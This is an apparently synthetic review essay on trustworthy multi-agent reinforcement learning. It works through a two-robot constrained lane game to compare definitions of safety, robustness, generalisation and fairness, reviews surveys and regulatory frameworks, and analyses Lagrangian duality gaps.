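# Trustworthy multi-agent reinforcement learning: safety, robustness, generalisation and ethical constraints as a combined standard

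## Learning with many agents: the basic model

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, vehicles or traffic signals, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's results depend on what the others do, which makes learning harder, and the outcome harder to vouch for, than with one agent. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) surveyed applications in nine fields, from smart transport to finance, and argued that real-world use calls for systems that people can trust. They studied four aspects of trustworthiness: safety, robustness, generalisation and ethical constraints. Without a formal model, it is hard to discuss what a single system needs to satisfy all four.

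In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step (for example, where a robot stands and what lies in front of it) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may attach a probability to each action instead of always picking the same one. The agent aims to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards, often by estimating a value function, which gives the expected return from a given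 state or from a given action in that state. Anything the designer leaves out of the reward has no influence on what the agent learns. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that badly defined rewards can therefore produce unintended behaviour.

### From one learner to several

The usual mathematical model of all this, the Markov decision process, has room for only one learner. Any other agent has to be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected to that restriction and proposed a model from game theory in its place. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a tuple

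⟨N, S, A¹, …, Aᴺ, R¹, …, Rᴺ, p, γ⟩

in which N is the number of agents, S is the set of states and Aⁱ is the set of actions open to agent i. The function p gives the probability of each next state, and Rⁱ gives agent i's reward. Both depend on the joint action, which contains one action from every agent. With N = 1 the model shrinks back to a Markov decision process.

The agents normally act at the same moment, so none can wait to see what the others do. In most applications each agent also sees only part of the state, called its observation, and must act on that and whatever it remembers. This makes the problem much harder. For one agent that sees the whole state, the computation needed to find an optimal policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the worst case for a cooperative team with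 partial views as roughly doubly exponential.

In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, in a fully competitive game their rewards add up to a constant, and all other games are mixed. Outside the cooperative case, there may be no joint policy (the collection of all the agents' policies) that is best for everyone. Researchers often look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, though an equilibrium can still be a poor result for every agent.

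### Two robots, two lanes

Suppose two robots each choose a lane, slow (action 1) or fast (action 2), without seeing the other's choice. They share one reward. If both choose the fast lane, they may collide, and the pair incurs a safety cost of 1. The expected cost may not exceed 1/2, and this limit makes the game a constrained Markov game. The numbers come from two matrices in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023). The robots are added here as an illustration.

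| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Shared reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 3 | 0 |
| slow | fast | 2 | 0 |
| fast | slow | 2 | 0 |
| fast | fast | 4 | 1 |

Let robot 1 take the fast lane with probability p and robot 2 with probability q, each choosing independently. Then

expected reward = 3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 4pq = 3 − p − q + 3pq

expected cost = pq

If each robot tosses its own fair coin, the four rows of the table are equally likely. The expected reward is (3 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.75 and the expected cost is 1/4, well within the limit. The robots do better if both stay in the slow lane, which earns 3 at no cost. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone lowers the reward to 2. Alatur and colleagues calculate that independent robots do best within the limit when each takes the fast lane with probability √½, about 0.71. The expected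 cost is then exactly 1/2, which is the limit, and the expected reward is about 3.09, only 0.09 more than when both stay in the slow lane.

Two robots would do better if they could see the same coin toss. If both go slow on heads and fast on tails, they earn 3.5 on average, again at a cost of 1/2. Robots that randomise separately cannot reach 3.5. This gap also causes a standard method of constrained optimisation to fail.

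### The moving target

The robots now learn which lane to take. If robot 2 takes the fast lane with probability q, robot 1's average reward is 2 + 2q in the fast lane and 3 − q in the slow lane, so the fast lane is better only when q is above 1/3. Early in training, robot 2 may be cautious, with q = 0.1. Robot 1 then averages 2.2 in the fast lane and 2.9 in the slow lane, so it learns to stay in the slow lane. Once robot 2 has moved to q = 0.6, the averages are 3.2 and 2.4, so what robot 1 learned is now wrong, even though the lanes have not changed.

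From each agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. The convergence proofs for single-agent methods assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply. Stored experience also becomes outdated, which is a practical problem because many modern algorithms learn by replaying it.

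More agents also make learning updates noisier. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, considered N agents that each choose between two actions and earn a reward only when their choices match. If every agent starts out choosing at random, the chance that an update based on one sample points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to (1/2)ᴺ. A shared reward can also credit the wrong agent. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe an agent that walks away from a resource just as its teammate collects another. Because the team reward goes up, the first agent learns to walk away.

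An early experiment by Littman shows that a win rate against one opponent can give a badly misleading picture of a policy. In a two-player game of soccer on a four-by-five grid, Littman used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, to train a policy against an opponent that moved at random. The policy won 99.4% of its completed games against a random opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written opponent and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Two policies from a modified method, which plans for the worst possible opponent, won 35.0% and 37.5% against challengers trained to beat them. This is a toy game, and the result is partly peculiar to it because Q-learning learns deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

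### Centralised training, decentralised execution

Lowe and colleagues observed that the environment is stationary once the learner knows every agent's action. In the two-robot game, the pair (fast, fast) gives a reward of 4 every time it occurs, however often robot 2 chooses fast. An algorithm that records joint actions therefore estimates a fixed quantity.

One could go further and let a central controller choose every agent's action. But N agents with ten actions each have 10ᴺ joint actions, and a deployed robot may have no reliable link to a controller. The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state, all agents' actions and even their policies. After deployment, each agent acts on its own observations. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally, and counts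 any information or coordination in training as centralised if the agents will lack it after deployment.

The approach needs a separate training phase and somewhere to pool the data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, warns that this may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy matters. The approach also raises a problem for trustworthiness, because once deployed, the agents no longer have the central view that helped them learn to avoid one another.

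Three families of algorithm of this type recur in the experiments. QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises, so the agents' individual best actions together form the team's best joint action. MADDPG (Lowe and colleagues) gives each agent an actor, which chooses actions from local observations, and a critic, which evaluates them during training using all agents' actions. MAPPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, takes a single-agent method that limits how much a policy can change in one update and adds a value function that uses global information during training.

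The choice of method affects what the agents can learn. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. The two-robot table shows such a game. If robot 1 switches from the slow lane to the fast one, the reward falls from 3 to 2 when robot 2 is slow but rises from 2 to 4 when robot 2 is fast, so no single ranking of robot 1's actions fits both cases.

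The benefit of central information is also less clear than the theory suggests. On most of the StarCraft combat maps that Yu and colleagues tested, MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX, and on one hard map it won 88.3% of games to QMIX's 9.4%. Yet a version whose value function used only local information did about as well as MAPPO on nearly all the maps. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the local version scored slightly higher than MAPPO with two players (an average of 24.00 against 23.89) but clearly lower with five (20.75 against 23.04). Even the "independent" agents in these tests mostly shared one set of network parameters, so their training was not really separate.

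### Four questions for the two robots

Suppose training has gone well and each robot takes the fast lane with probability 0.71. The robots stay just within the cost limit, but the limit applies to an average, and on half of all runs both robots are in the fast lane together. Whether this counts as safe depends on whether one cares about the long-run rate of dangerous events or about every single one.

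A disturbance can push the expected cost over the limit. Suppose a steering fault puts each robot in the fast lane on one in ten of the occasions when it chose the slow one. The chance that a given robot is in the fast lane rises to about 0.74, and the expected cost rises to 0.54, which is over the limit. The expected reward also rises, from 3.09 to 3.15, so an operator who monitored only the reward would think the system had improved.

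The two robots arrived at their 0.71 probability of taking the fast lane together, and the result does not carry over to an unfamiliar partner. If one of them is paired with a newcomer that always takes the fast lane, the expected cost rises to 0.71. With a newcomer that always stays slow, the cost is zero, but the reward falls to 2.29. Never leaving the slow lane is not a complete solution either. It keeps the cost at zero with any partner, but beside the fast newcomer it earns a reward of 2, while going fast half the time would earn 3 and still respect the limit.

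The outcome can also be unfair to those affected. Suppose each robot delivers to its own street. If robot 1 always takes the fast lane and robot 2 does so half the time, the cost is again 1/2 and the reward is 3, nearly as good as the optimum. Robot 1's street always gets the quick service, while robot 2's street gets it only half the time. The table doesn't show this difference, because it has one reward for both robots and no entry for the people waiting. Someone has to decide whose interests to measure before any algorithm can take them into account.

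### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried to answer these questions in several ways. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but doesn't apply outside them. Training experiments in simulation show how particular algorithms behave under controlled changes in conditions, sometimes on a very large scale. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on more than 82,620 experiments with 13 types of uncertainty. A failure search, of which Littman's challengers are an early example, tries to break a trained policy; it can establish that a weakness exists but not that none remain. Held-out tests use partners or environments excluded from training to check whether a skill carries over to new conditions. Studies with human participants show how well a policy works with partners whose behaviour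 wasn't programmed, and what those people think of it. Observations of physical and deployed systems include real sensors, delays and bystanders, but seldom the comparisons needed to establish why something worked or failed.

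## How surveys and official documents define the four requirements

The four-part standard grew out of a three-part one for single agents. Xu, Liu and colleagues formally defined robustness, safety and generalisability in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). They called these properties intrinsic because the definitions take the agent's goals and setting as given. They classed ethics, privacy, fairness and explainability as extrinsic because these involve human judgement, and left them for future work. A year later, Zhou and colleagues applied the three intrinsic properties to teams of agents and added ethical constraints. They argued that teams need separate treatment because people have to trust the agents' joint behaviour as well as each agent's policy, and because one agent's bad decision can ruin the task for the whole team.

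### Three definitions for a single agent

For robustness, Xu and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over U in F, of J(π, U)

Here J is the expected return and U is the uncertain element, which may be the agent's observations, its actions, the rewards or the way the environment responds. F is the uncertainty set, the range of disturbances that the policy must withstand. One can picture an adversary who studies the policy and then picks the most damaging disturbance in F. A larger set gives a stronger guarantee but usually a more cautious policy.

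In their basic definition, a safe policy has the highest expected return among the policies whose expected total cost per episode stays within a threshold κ. A stricter definition can limit the cost at every state instead of the episode's total. It can also apply the limit to every policy the agent tries during training instead of only the finished one. For the two robots, a limit of 1/2 at every state would rule out being in the fast lane together, since that costs 1. Their best option would then be to stay in the slow lane.

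Safety constraints matter when unsafe policies bring higher rewards. Xu and colleagues call such policies tempting. If both robots always go fast, their reward is 4 instead of 3.09, but they incur twice the permitted cost. An algorithm that follows the reward will move towards that policy.

Their definition of generalisation adds a context z, which stands for one version of the environment, such as a particular road surface or camera angle. The agent trains on contexts from one distribution, and its score is its average performance on contexts from another:

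expected value of P(π, z), with z drawn from ρ_test

The definition allows the agent some practice in the test environments; if it gets none, the test is zero-shot. The training and test distributions may be the same, in which case the difficulty is that the agent has seen only a sample. They may also differ, or the test distribution may keep changing. A subtle case is a new combination of familiar conditions, as when an agent trained on dry roads by day, dry roads by night and wet roads by day meets a wet road at night.

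Robustness therefore concerns the worst case, while generalisation concerns an average. Xu and colleagues describe the difference as one between worst-case and natural shifts in conditions. They also stress that safety, robustness and generalisation overlap, since an agent that becomes dangerous in a new environment or under attack was never really safe. In their view, building a system that has all three and still performs its task well was an open problem that researchers had rarely studied.

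### The same requirements for a team

Zhou and colleagues define safety with a constrained Markov game. All agents share a reward R, and agent i has its own cost functions Cⁱⱼ, each with a limit cⁱⱼ. The agents should

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cⁱⱼ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ cⁱⱼ for every agent i and every cost j

where aₜ is the joint action at step t. Because the costs depend on the joint action, an agent can break its limit through no fault of its own.

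The factor γᵗ in the constraint discounts later costs, just as it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a collision at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the total, so a policy could meet a strict limit and still crash late in most episodes. Xu and colleagues add up costs without discounting, so the same policy could be unsafe under their definition.

For robustness, Zhou and colleagues give two games. In one, an adversary distorts what some or all of the agents observe. The function ν turns the true state into the distorted one, and agent i's value is

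Vⁱ(s) = max over πⁱ, min over ν, of Σₐ π(a | s, ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [Rⁱ(s, a, s′) + γVⁱ(s′)]

In words, agent i picks its policy, the adversary picks the distortion that hurts agent i most, and the value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the team ends up. The other game is a robust Markov game, in which the agents see correctly but have the wrong model of the world. The reward function and the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set:

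Vⁱ(s) = max over πⁱ, min over R̂ⁱ and p̂, of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) [R̂ⁱ(s, a, s′) + γVⁱ(s′)]

These definitions are less compatible than their shared notation suggests. The safety game has one reward for the whole team, while the robust games have one per agent. Each agent in the robust games also faces its own worst-case environment. The environment that is worst for one agent may be good for another, so these worst cases may not be able to occur together.

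A bigger gap is that neither robust game includes a cost. In the two-robot example, the steering fault raises the reward but also pushes the expected cost over its limit, so an adversary trying to lower the reward would never choose it. The robots therefore pass the safety test, which assumes no fault. The fault also does not count against them in the robustness test, which measures only reward, even though it makes them break the cost limit.

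Zhou and colleagues define generalisation only in words, as the capacity to transfer knowledge and skills to new and different environments without significant modification or retraining. They do not say how different the environments should be, how much retraining is significant or how to score the result. Xu and colleagues' formula could fill this gap if the context z included the other agents' policies, since an unfamiliar partner changes an agent's situation as much as an unfamiliar road does.

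The ethical constraints are privacy, fairness and transparency. Transparency consists of explainability (the system can give a reason for its output that people understand) and interpretability (people can follow its inner workings). None of these comes with a formula or a threshold, so a designer could not check whether a policy meets them.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing safety methods suit small numbers of agents and mostly assume an environment that does not change. Work on robustness tends to treat disturbed states, actions or policies one at a time, and attacking a system cannot cover every possible disturbance. The field also lacks good measures of a whole team's robustness. Research on generalisation has concentrated on machines and neglected the variety of human behaviour, although a traffic-signal controller, for example, has to work in different cities and at different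 times of day. Zhou and colleagues describe research on fairness as limited, and discuss only three multi-agent papers on it. People complicate all four requirements because they intervene, change their minds and sometimes act maliciously. The survey treats the requirements in separate sections and never states a condition that one system would have to meet to satisfy them all.

### Disagreements over "safe" and "robust"

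Other researchers use the same words differently. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) collected published definitions and found four meanings of "safe": performing consistently, keeping within constraints, pursuing the objective people intended, and letting people intervene. Their own definition includes all four, and they note that it already covers robustness. By that standard, the constrained game of Zhou and colleagues captures only part of safety, because a team can satisfy every constraint while pursuing a badly chosen reward, and the game doesn't require an emergency stop.

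Even the narrower meaning covers more than one kind of limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish limits on the expected cost, limits on the probability that the cost exceeds some level, and limits that apply at every step. Researchers also differ on when the limits should start to apply. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal as satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment, whereas Xu and colleagues assume by default that only the finished policy has to be safe. This difference matters a great deal for robots that learn on a factory floor but little for agents that learn in a simulator.

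The disagreement over robustness is more fundamental. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues define the robustness of a policy as its average return over a distribution of disturbances:

J_robust(π) = average over u of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], with disturbance u present throughout

Suppose one team earns 10 under nine of ten equally likely disturbances and nothing under the tenth, while another earns 8 under all ten. The first team is more robust if robustness means average performance (9 against 8), but much less robust if it means worst-case performance (0 against 8). Both definitions are reasonable, but a reader told only that a method "improves robustness" can't tell which team it would favour.

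In practice, Li and colleagues' results mix averages and worst cases. Some of the disturbances they test are attacks designed to do as much damage as possible, and when they vary physical properties such as mass and speed, they run 50 trials and report the worst result.

They also separate robustness from resilience, the ability to recover after a disturbance has ended. They measure it by starting the agents in a state that a disturbance has produced, and then letting them act without further interference:

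J_resilience(π) = average over u of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], starting from the disturbed state s_u

Li and colleagues use the example of a power grid, where robustness is how well the grid keeps working through sensor noise or an earthquake, and resilience is how well it stabilises afterwards. A system can have one without the other. A policy may recover from many odd starting positions but fail under constant noise because its fine control is poor. Another may handle constant noise but never have been trained on the kind of state that follows an accident. Li and colleagues regard resilience as a narrow, practical form of generalisation, so although many papers treat it as part of robustness, it may belong under generalisation.

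### Putting a number on fairness

"Fairness" has at least two meanings. Zhou and colleagues explain it as avoiding discrimination against people because of characteristics such as race, gender, age or religion. But in two of the three multi-agent papers they discuss, the aim is to combine fairness with efficiency among agents, which need not represent social groups. For example, a fleet of delivery robots could share work evenly among its robots and still neglect a poor neighbourhood.

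For an even distribution there is a standard measure, Jain's fairness index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe introduced in 1984 for the sharing of computer resources. If N agents receive x₁, …, x_N, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N(x₁² + … + x_N²)]

If three agents receive rewards of 6, 3 and 3, the square of the total is 12² = 144. The squares of the rewards add up to 36 + 9 + 9 = 54, and multiplying by the number of agents gives 162, so the index J is 144/162, or about 0.89. With the same total, J is 1 if each agent receives 4, 2/3 if two agents receive 6 each and the third receives nothing, and 1/3 if one agent receives all 12. For three agents with non-negative rewards, 1/3 is the lowest possible value.

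The index ignores how much there is to share. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 score a perfect 1, although every agent would be better off with 6, 3 and 3. The index also changes when a designer adds an arbitrary constant to every agent's reward, which in a task of fixed length doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding 10 to each total in the example gives 16, 13 and 13 and raises the index from 0.89 to 0.99, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Negative rewards, which are common, are a worse problem because they can push the index below its supposed minimum. Rewards of 2, −1 and −1, for example, give an index of 0. A fairness limit therefore means little unless the designer states what is being shared and where zero lies. Delivery times or hours of green light are usually better measures to use than the algorithm's reward.

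### How later reviews use the standard

The four-part definition has had some influence, though its contents change from one review to the next. In *Trustworthiness in multi-agent UAV systems*, Le, Minghim and colleagues (2024; proceedings published 2025) reviewed work on groups of drones. They adopt Zhou and colleagues' definition of trustworthy systems as safe, robust, generalisable and able to learn under ethical constraints. They then review six features: safety, robustness, privacy, accountability, explainability and fairness. Accountability is new, and generalisation has moved to a list of future challenges, alongside scalability, security and energy use. Fairness has also changed, and for drones that relay phone signals it can mean balancing service between users with strong and weak connections.

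*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents in general, gives a different list: safety, robustness, privacy and system security. Safety and robustness appear in every list. Generalisation seems the most likely to be left out, perhaps because people think of it as ordinary good performance.

Surveys like these are good at showing how researchers use their terms and where there is little work, but they are much weaker evidence that a method works. Zhou and colleagues, for example, summarise one approach to safety as ensuring safety without sacrificing the quality of the policy, but do not give the assumptions behind the guarantee. A topic may also have many papers because it is fashionable or convenient to study. Xu and colleagues found that most of the generalisation work they classified varied the physics of the environment, and suggested that this was because so many researchers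 want to move robots from simulation to reality. A survey also cannot show that the four requirements are compatible by finding separate papers that meet each one, because that takes a proof or an experiment on a single system.

### Official lists

Official bodies have compiled their own lists of requirements, mostly for single AI systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. According to the summary in The IT Law Wiki, each of the three is necessary but not sufficient, so the guidelines also set a combined standard. Their seven requirements cover human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

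Safety and robustness thus form one requirement. PANELFIT, a European research project on the ethics and law of data, lists the requirement's four parts as resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Generalisation is not listed separately, though reliability comes close. The guidelines' ethical requirements go well beyond those of Zhou and colleagues, covering human oversight, accountability and environmental effects.

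The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. This list is the closest match to the four requirements. NIST treats robustness and generalisability as the same thing, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. It uses "resilience" much as Li and colleagues do, to mean a return to normal after something goes wrong. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict and that addressing them individually will not make a system trustworthy.

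The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (Article 15). Such systems include safety components in the management of road traffic, so the article could apply to some learned traffic controllers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, and is meant to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that would make them measurable. The duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

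| Document | Safety | Robustness | Generalisation | Ethical constraints | Interacting learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Yes, together with robustness | Yes | Not named | Yes, a longer list | Not among the seven requirements |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of robustness | Yes | Not among the characteristics |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Partly, through backup and fail-safe plans | Yes | Partly, as consistent performance | Only biased feedback loops | Partly, as interaction with other systems |

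Article 15 comes closest to addressing the multi-agent problem. It requires resilience to faults that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems, and it covers systems that keep learning after release and may learn from their own biased outputs. That would include a learned traffic signal whose neighbour behaves oddly. But the article has no test for learners that work properly alone but fail as a group, and it is not obvious who would be responsible for such a failure if they came from different companies.

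### One criterion for all four

To ask whether a system meets the whole standard, one needs a single condition to check. The one below is a new construction from the parts above, and none of these documents contains it. Let π be the policy of the agents that a designer controls, U a set of disturbances and M a class of partners that the agents may meet. The designer should

maximise the lowest expected return over all u in U and all m in M

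subject to, for every u in U and every m in M,

expected cost j ≤ cⱼ for every safety cost j

fairness index ≥ f

The cost limits represent safety, and the fairness floor f represents one of the ethical constraints. "Every u" expresses robustness, and "every m" expresses generalisation, provided that M includes partners not used in training. U can also include new environments. Privacy and transparency need their own conditions because they concern what a system reveals and whether people can understand it. Because the limits apply under every disturbance, a system with the steering fault fails this criterion, even though it can meet the separate definitions.

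Suppose a designer controls robot 1, which takes the fast lane with probability p. Robot 1 will meet newcomers that take the fast lane with a probability anywhere from 1/5 to 1. The set U contains normal operation and the steering fault, which sends a robot that chose the slow lane into the fast lane one time in ten. The cost limit is still 1/2. Each street's benefit is the share of runs in which its robot is in the fast lane. Fairness requires a Jain index of at least 0.8, so neither of the two streets may get fast service more than three times as often as the other.

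Safety is hardest to meet when the newcomer always goes fast and the fault is present. The expected cost is then 0.1 + 0.9p, so p can be at most 4/9, or about 0.44. Fairness is hardest to meet with the same newcomer but without the fault. The newcomer's street then always gets fast service, and robot 1's street must get it at least a third of the time, so p must be at least 1/3, which rules out staying in the slow lane. Within these limits, the best guaranteed reward is about 2.66, at p = 1/3. That is less than the original pair's 3.09, but it holds with every newcomer in the class.

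Replacing "for every" with an average would produce a different standard. Ignoring the fault, if half the newcomers go fast one time in five and half always do, the average expected cost is 0.6p. A limit on the average would let p rise to 5/6, whereas a limit for every newcomer would cap it at 1/2. At p = 5/6, robot 1 and a newcomer that always goes fast would be in the fast lane together on 83% of runs, but the low cost with cautious newcomers would keep the average within the limit. If nine in ten newcomers were cautious, robot 1 could go fast every time and still pass. The average version thus depends on a forecast of whom the robot will meet, and it allows a system to put some people at high risk as long as enough others are at low risk.

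Averages are popular because one can estimate them from a sample. One failure refutes a claim about every member of a large set, but fifty successful trials do not establish it. That takes a proof or a check of every case. A "for every" requirement can also be impossible to meet. If the class included a newcomer that never goes fast, its street would get no fast service in normal operation, and no choice of p could satisfy the fairness floor with both that newcomer and the one that always goes fast. Xu and colleagues describe a distributionally robust compromise, in which the designer specifies a set of plausible distributions and plans for the worst one. For the robots, that might mean allowing for anything from a tenth to a half of newcomers always going fast. The resulting policies are less conservative, but someone still has to decide which distributions are plausible.

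## What has been proved about safety

Researchers have proved safety results for teams of learning agents using two main methods, constrained optimisation and shielding. Constrained optimisation maximises a team's reward while keeping its expected safety cost within a limit. A shield blocks any action that could break a formal rule, without changing the learning algorithm. The two kinds of guarantee differ considerably. Some published theorems also hold under narrower conditions than originally stated.

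### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit on safety cost with a penalty. Each unit of cost lowers the agents' reward by λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the agents train as if they had no constraint. The algorithm raises λ when their average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is below the limit. The designer doesn't have to guess the right λ and can train the agents with any ordinary learning algorithm. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the mainstream approach to constrained cooperative problems.

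In the two-robot game, the robots take the fast lane with probabilities p and q, and the expected cost pq may not exceed 1/2. With a price on cost, they try to maximise

L = 3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(1/2 − pq)

The last term is a charge when the cost is over the limit and a credit when it is under.

The answer depends on whether the policy or the price is chosen first. In the primal problem, the robots commit to p and q, and the price is then set to make L as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the limit, the price can rise without bound, so the robots have to respect the limit, and the best value they can reach is the same 3.09 as before. In the dual problem, the price is set first, and the robots respond with the policy that maximises L. The solution is the price that makes this maximum as small as possible. The dual value is never below the primal value. If the two are equal, the problem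 has strong duality, and searching for the right price makes sense. Constrained problems with a single agent have strong duality.

For a fixed price, L changes in a straight line as either robot varies its own probability, so a pair of definite choices always achieves the maximum. The candidates are:

- both slow: 3 + λ/2
- both fast: 4 − λ/2
- one of each: 2 + λ/2

When the Lagrange multiplier is below 1, the robots do best if both go fast, and when it is above 1, they do best if both go slow. At exactly 1, both options give 3.5, which is the dual value. This is 0.41 more than the most that independent robots can earn within the limit. Alatur and colleagues point out that "both always go fast" is a solution of the dual, although it incurs twice the permitted cost.

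In the same example, suppose the robots responded fully to each penalty weight during training. While the weight is below 1, both go fast and break the limit, so the weight rises. Once it passes 1, both go slow and the weight falls again. The robots keep switching and never settle on the best probability, 0.71. Even at the ideal weight of 1, that policy scores 3.09, while both going fast and both going slow score 3.5, so a search based on penalty weights would discard it.

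A shared coin toss, which sends the robots either both slow or both fast, earns the same 3.5 within the limit. Chen and colleagues proved that the dual value always equals the most the team could earn within the limit if its members could coordinate their random choices. When a penalty in the reward replaces the limit, the team faces an ordinary cooperative game, which always has a best policy without randomness. Independent agents can follow that policy as well as a central controller can, so the dual value is the same for both. Strong duality holds for a central controller, so this value is also the most it can earn within the limit. An independent team therefore has a gap exactly when every best coordinated policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

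This also explains why the Lagrangian method often works. If each agent chooses independently under the best coordinated policy, there is no gap. Alatur and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Lagrangian methods did well on cooperative problems without any guarantee.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the standard price-based algorithm and bounded how far its policies break the constraints. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, but the other is twice the duality gap and stays the same however long the agents train. They also proposed an algorithm that works on the constrained problem directly, without prices. Its bound has a different leftover term, which disappears only if the team's value function splits up among the agents in a particular way. They constructed one example in which the price-based algorithm always produces policies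 that break the constraints while the direct one converges to the best policy, and another in which the roles are reversed. Newer work has begun to allow for a non-zero duality gap, as in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024).

### Two theorems in conflict

One published theorem appears to contradict all of this. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) presents a proof that strong duality holds for cooperative teams whose members see only part of the state. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) A shorter paper from the same year, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, contains the same claim.

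The theorem's model includes full observation as a special case, so partial observation does not explain the difference. Shared randomness does not explain it either, because both papers stress that each agent randomises independently. The two-robot game meets the theorem's conditions if, after one move, it passes to a final state with no further rewards or costs. Its costs are bounded, it has finitely many actions, and a team that stays in the slow lane remains strictly below the cost limit. So the theorem and the counterexample cannot both be right, and anyone can check the counterexample by hand.

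The problem seems to be in a step about convexity. The proof uses a minimax theorem, which allows the policy and the price to be chosen in either order if the policies form a convex set and the objective is convex on it. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. An even mixture of "both slow" and "both fast" is the shared coin toss, which independent robots cannot carry out, so their policies don't form a convex set in this sense. Averaging the probabilities instead gives p = q = 1/2, which the robots can carry out. But that policy earns 2.75, less than the 3.5 halfway between the two extremes, so the objective doesn't meet the convexity condition.

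*On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) takes the opposite position to the same researchers' earlier work. It states that strong duality may fail when agents randomise independently, and that joint randomisation is in general necessary. The results therefore differ in whether they assume common randomness. Strong duality can hold for a team with common randomness, as it does for a single controller, but the two robots are a counterexample when there is none.

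Agents can share randomness with little communication. Khan and Subramanian proved that, if the number of possible observations is finite, one shared random draw at the start can achieve everything that a coordinator randomising at every step could. One agent can make the draw and tell the others. The two robots could also carry identical lists of random numbers and need no radio link. If they used different entries at the same step, the tosses would become independent, the reward would drop to 2.75 and the cost to 1/4, so the failure would be harmless in this game, though it might not be in others.

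Even with a shared coin, the correct penalty weight doesn't guarantee a safe policy. At a weight of 1, a central controller scores the same whether it sends both robots slow, sends both fast or mixes the two in any proportion, but only mixtures that send them fast at most half the time are within the limit. Khan and Subramanian noted this about their own algorithm in 2023, but expected it to matter little in training because the weight keeps adjusting in response to violations. That gives some reassurance about long-run averages, but much less to an operator who stops training and deploys whichever policy the robots have at that moment.

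### Small steps, one agent at a time

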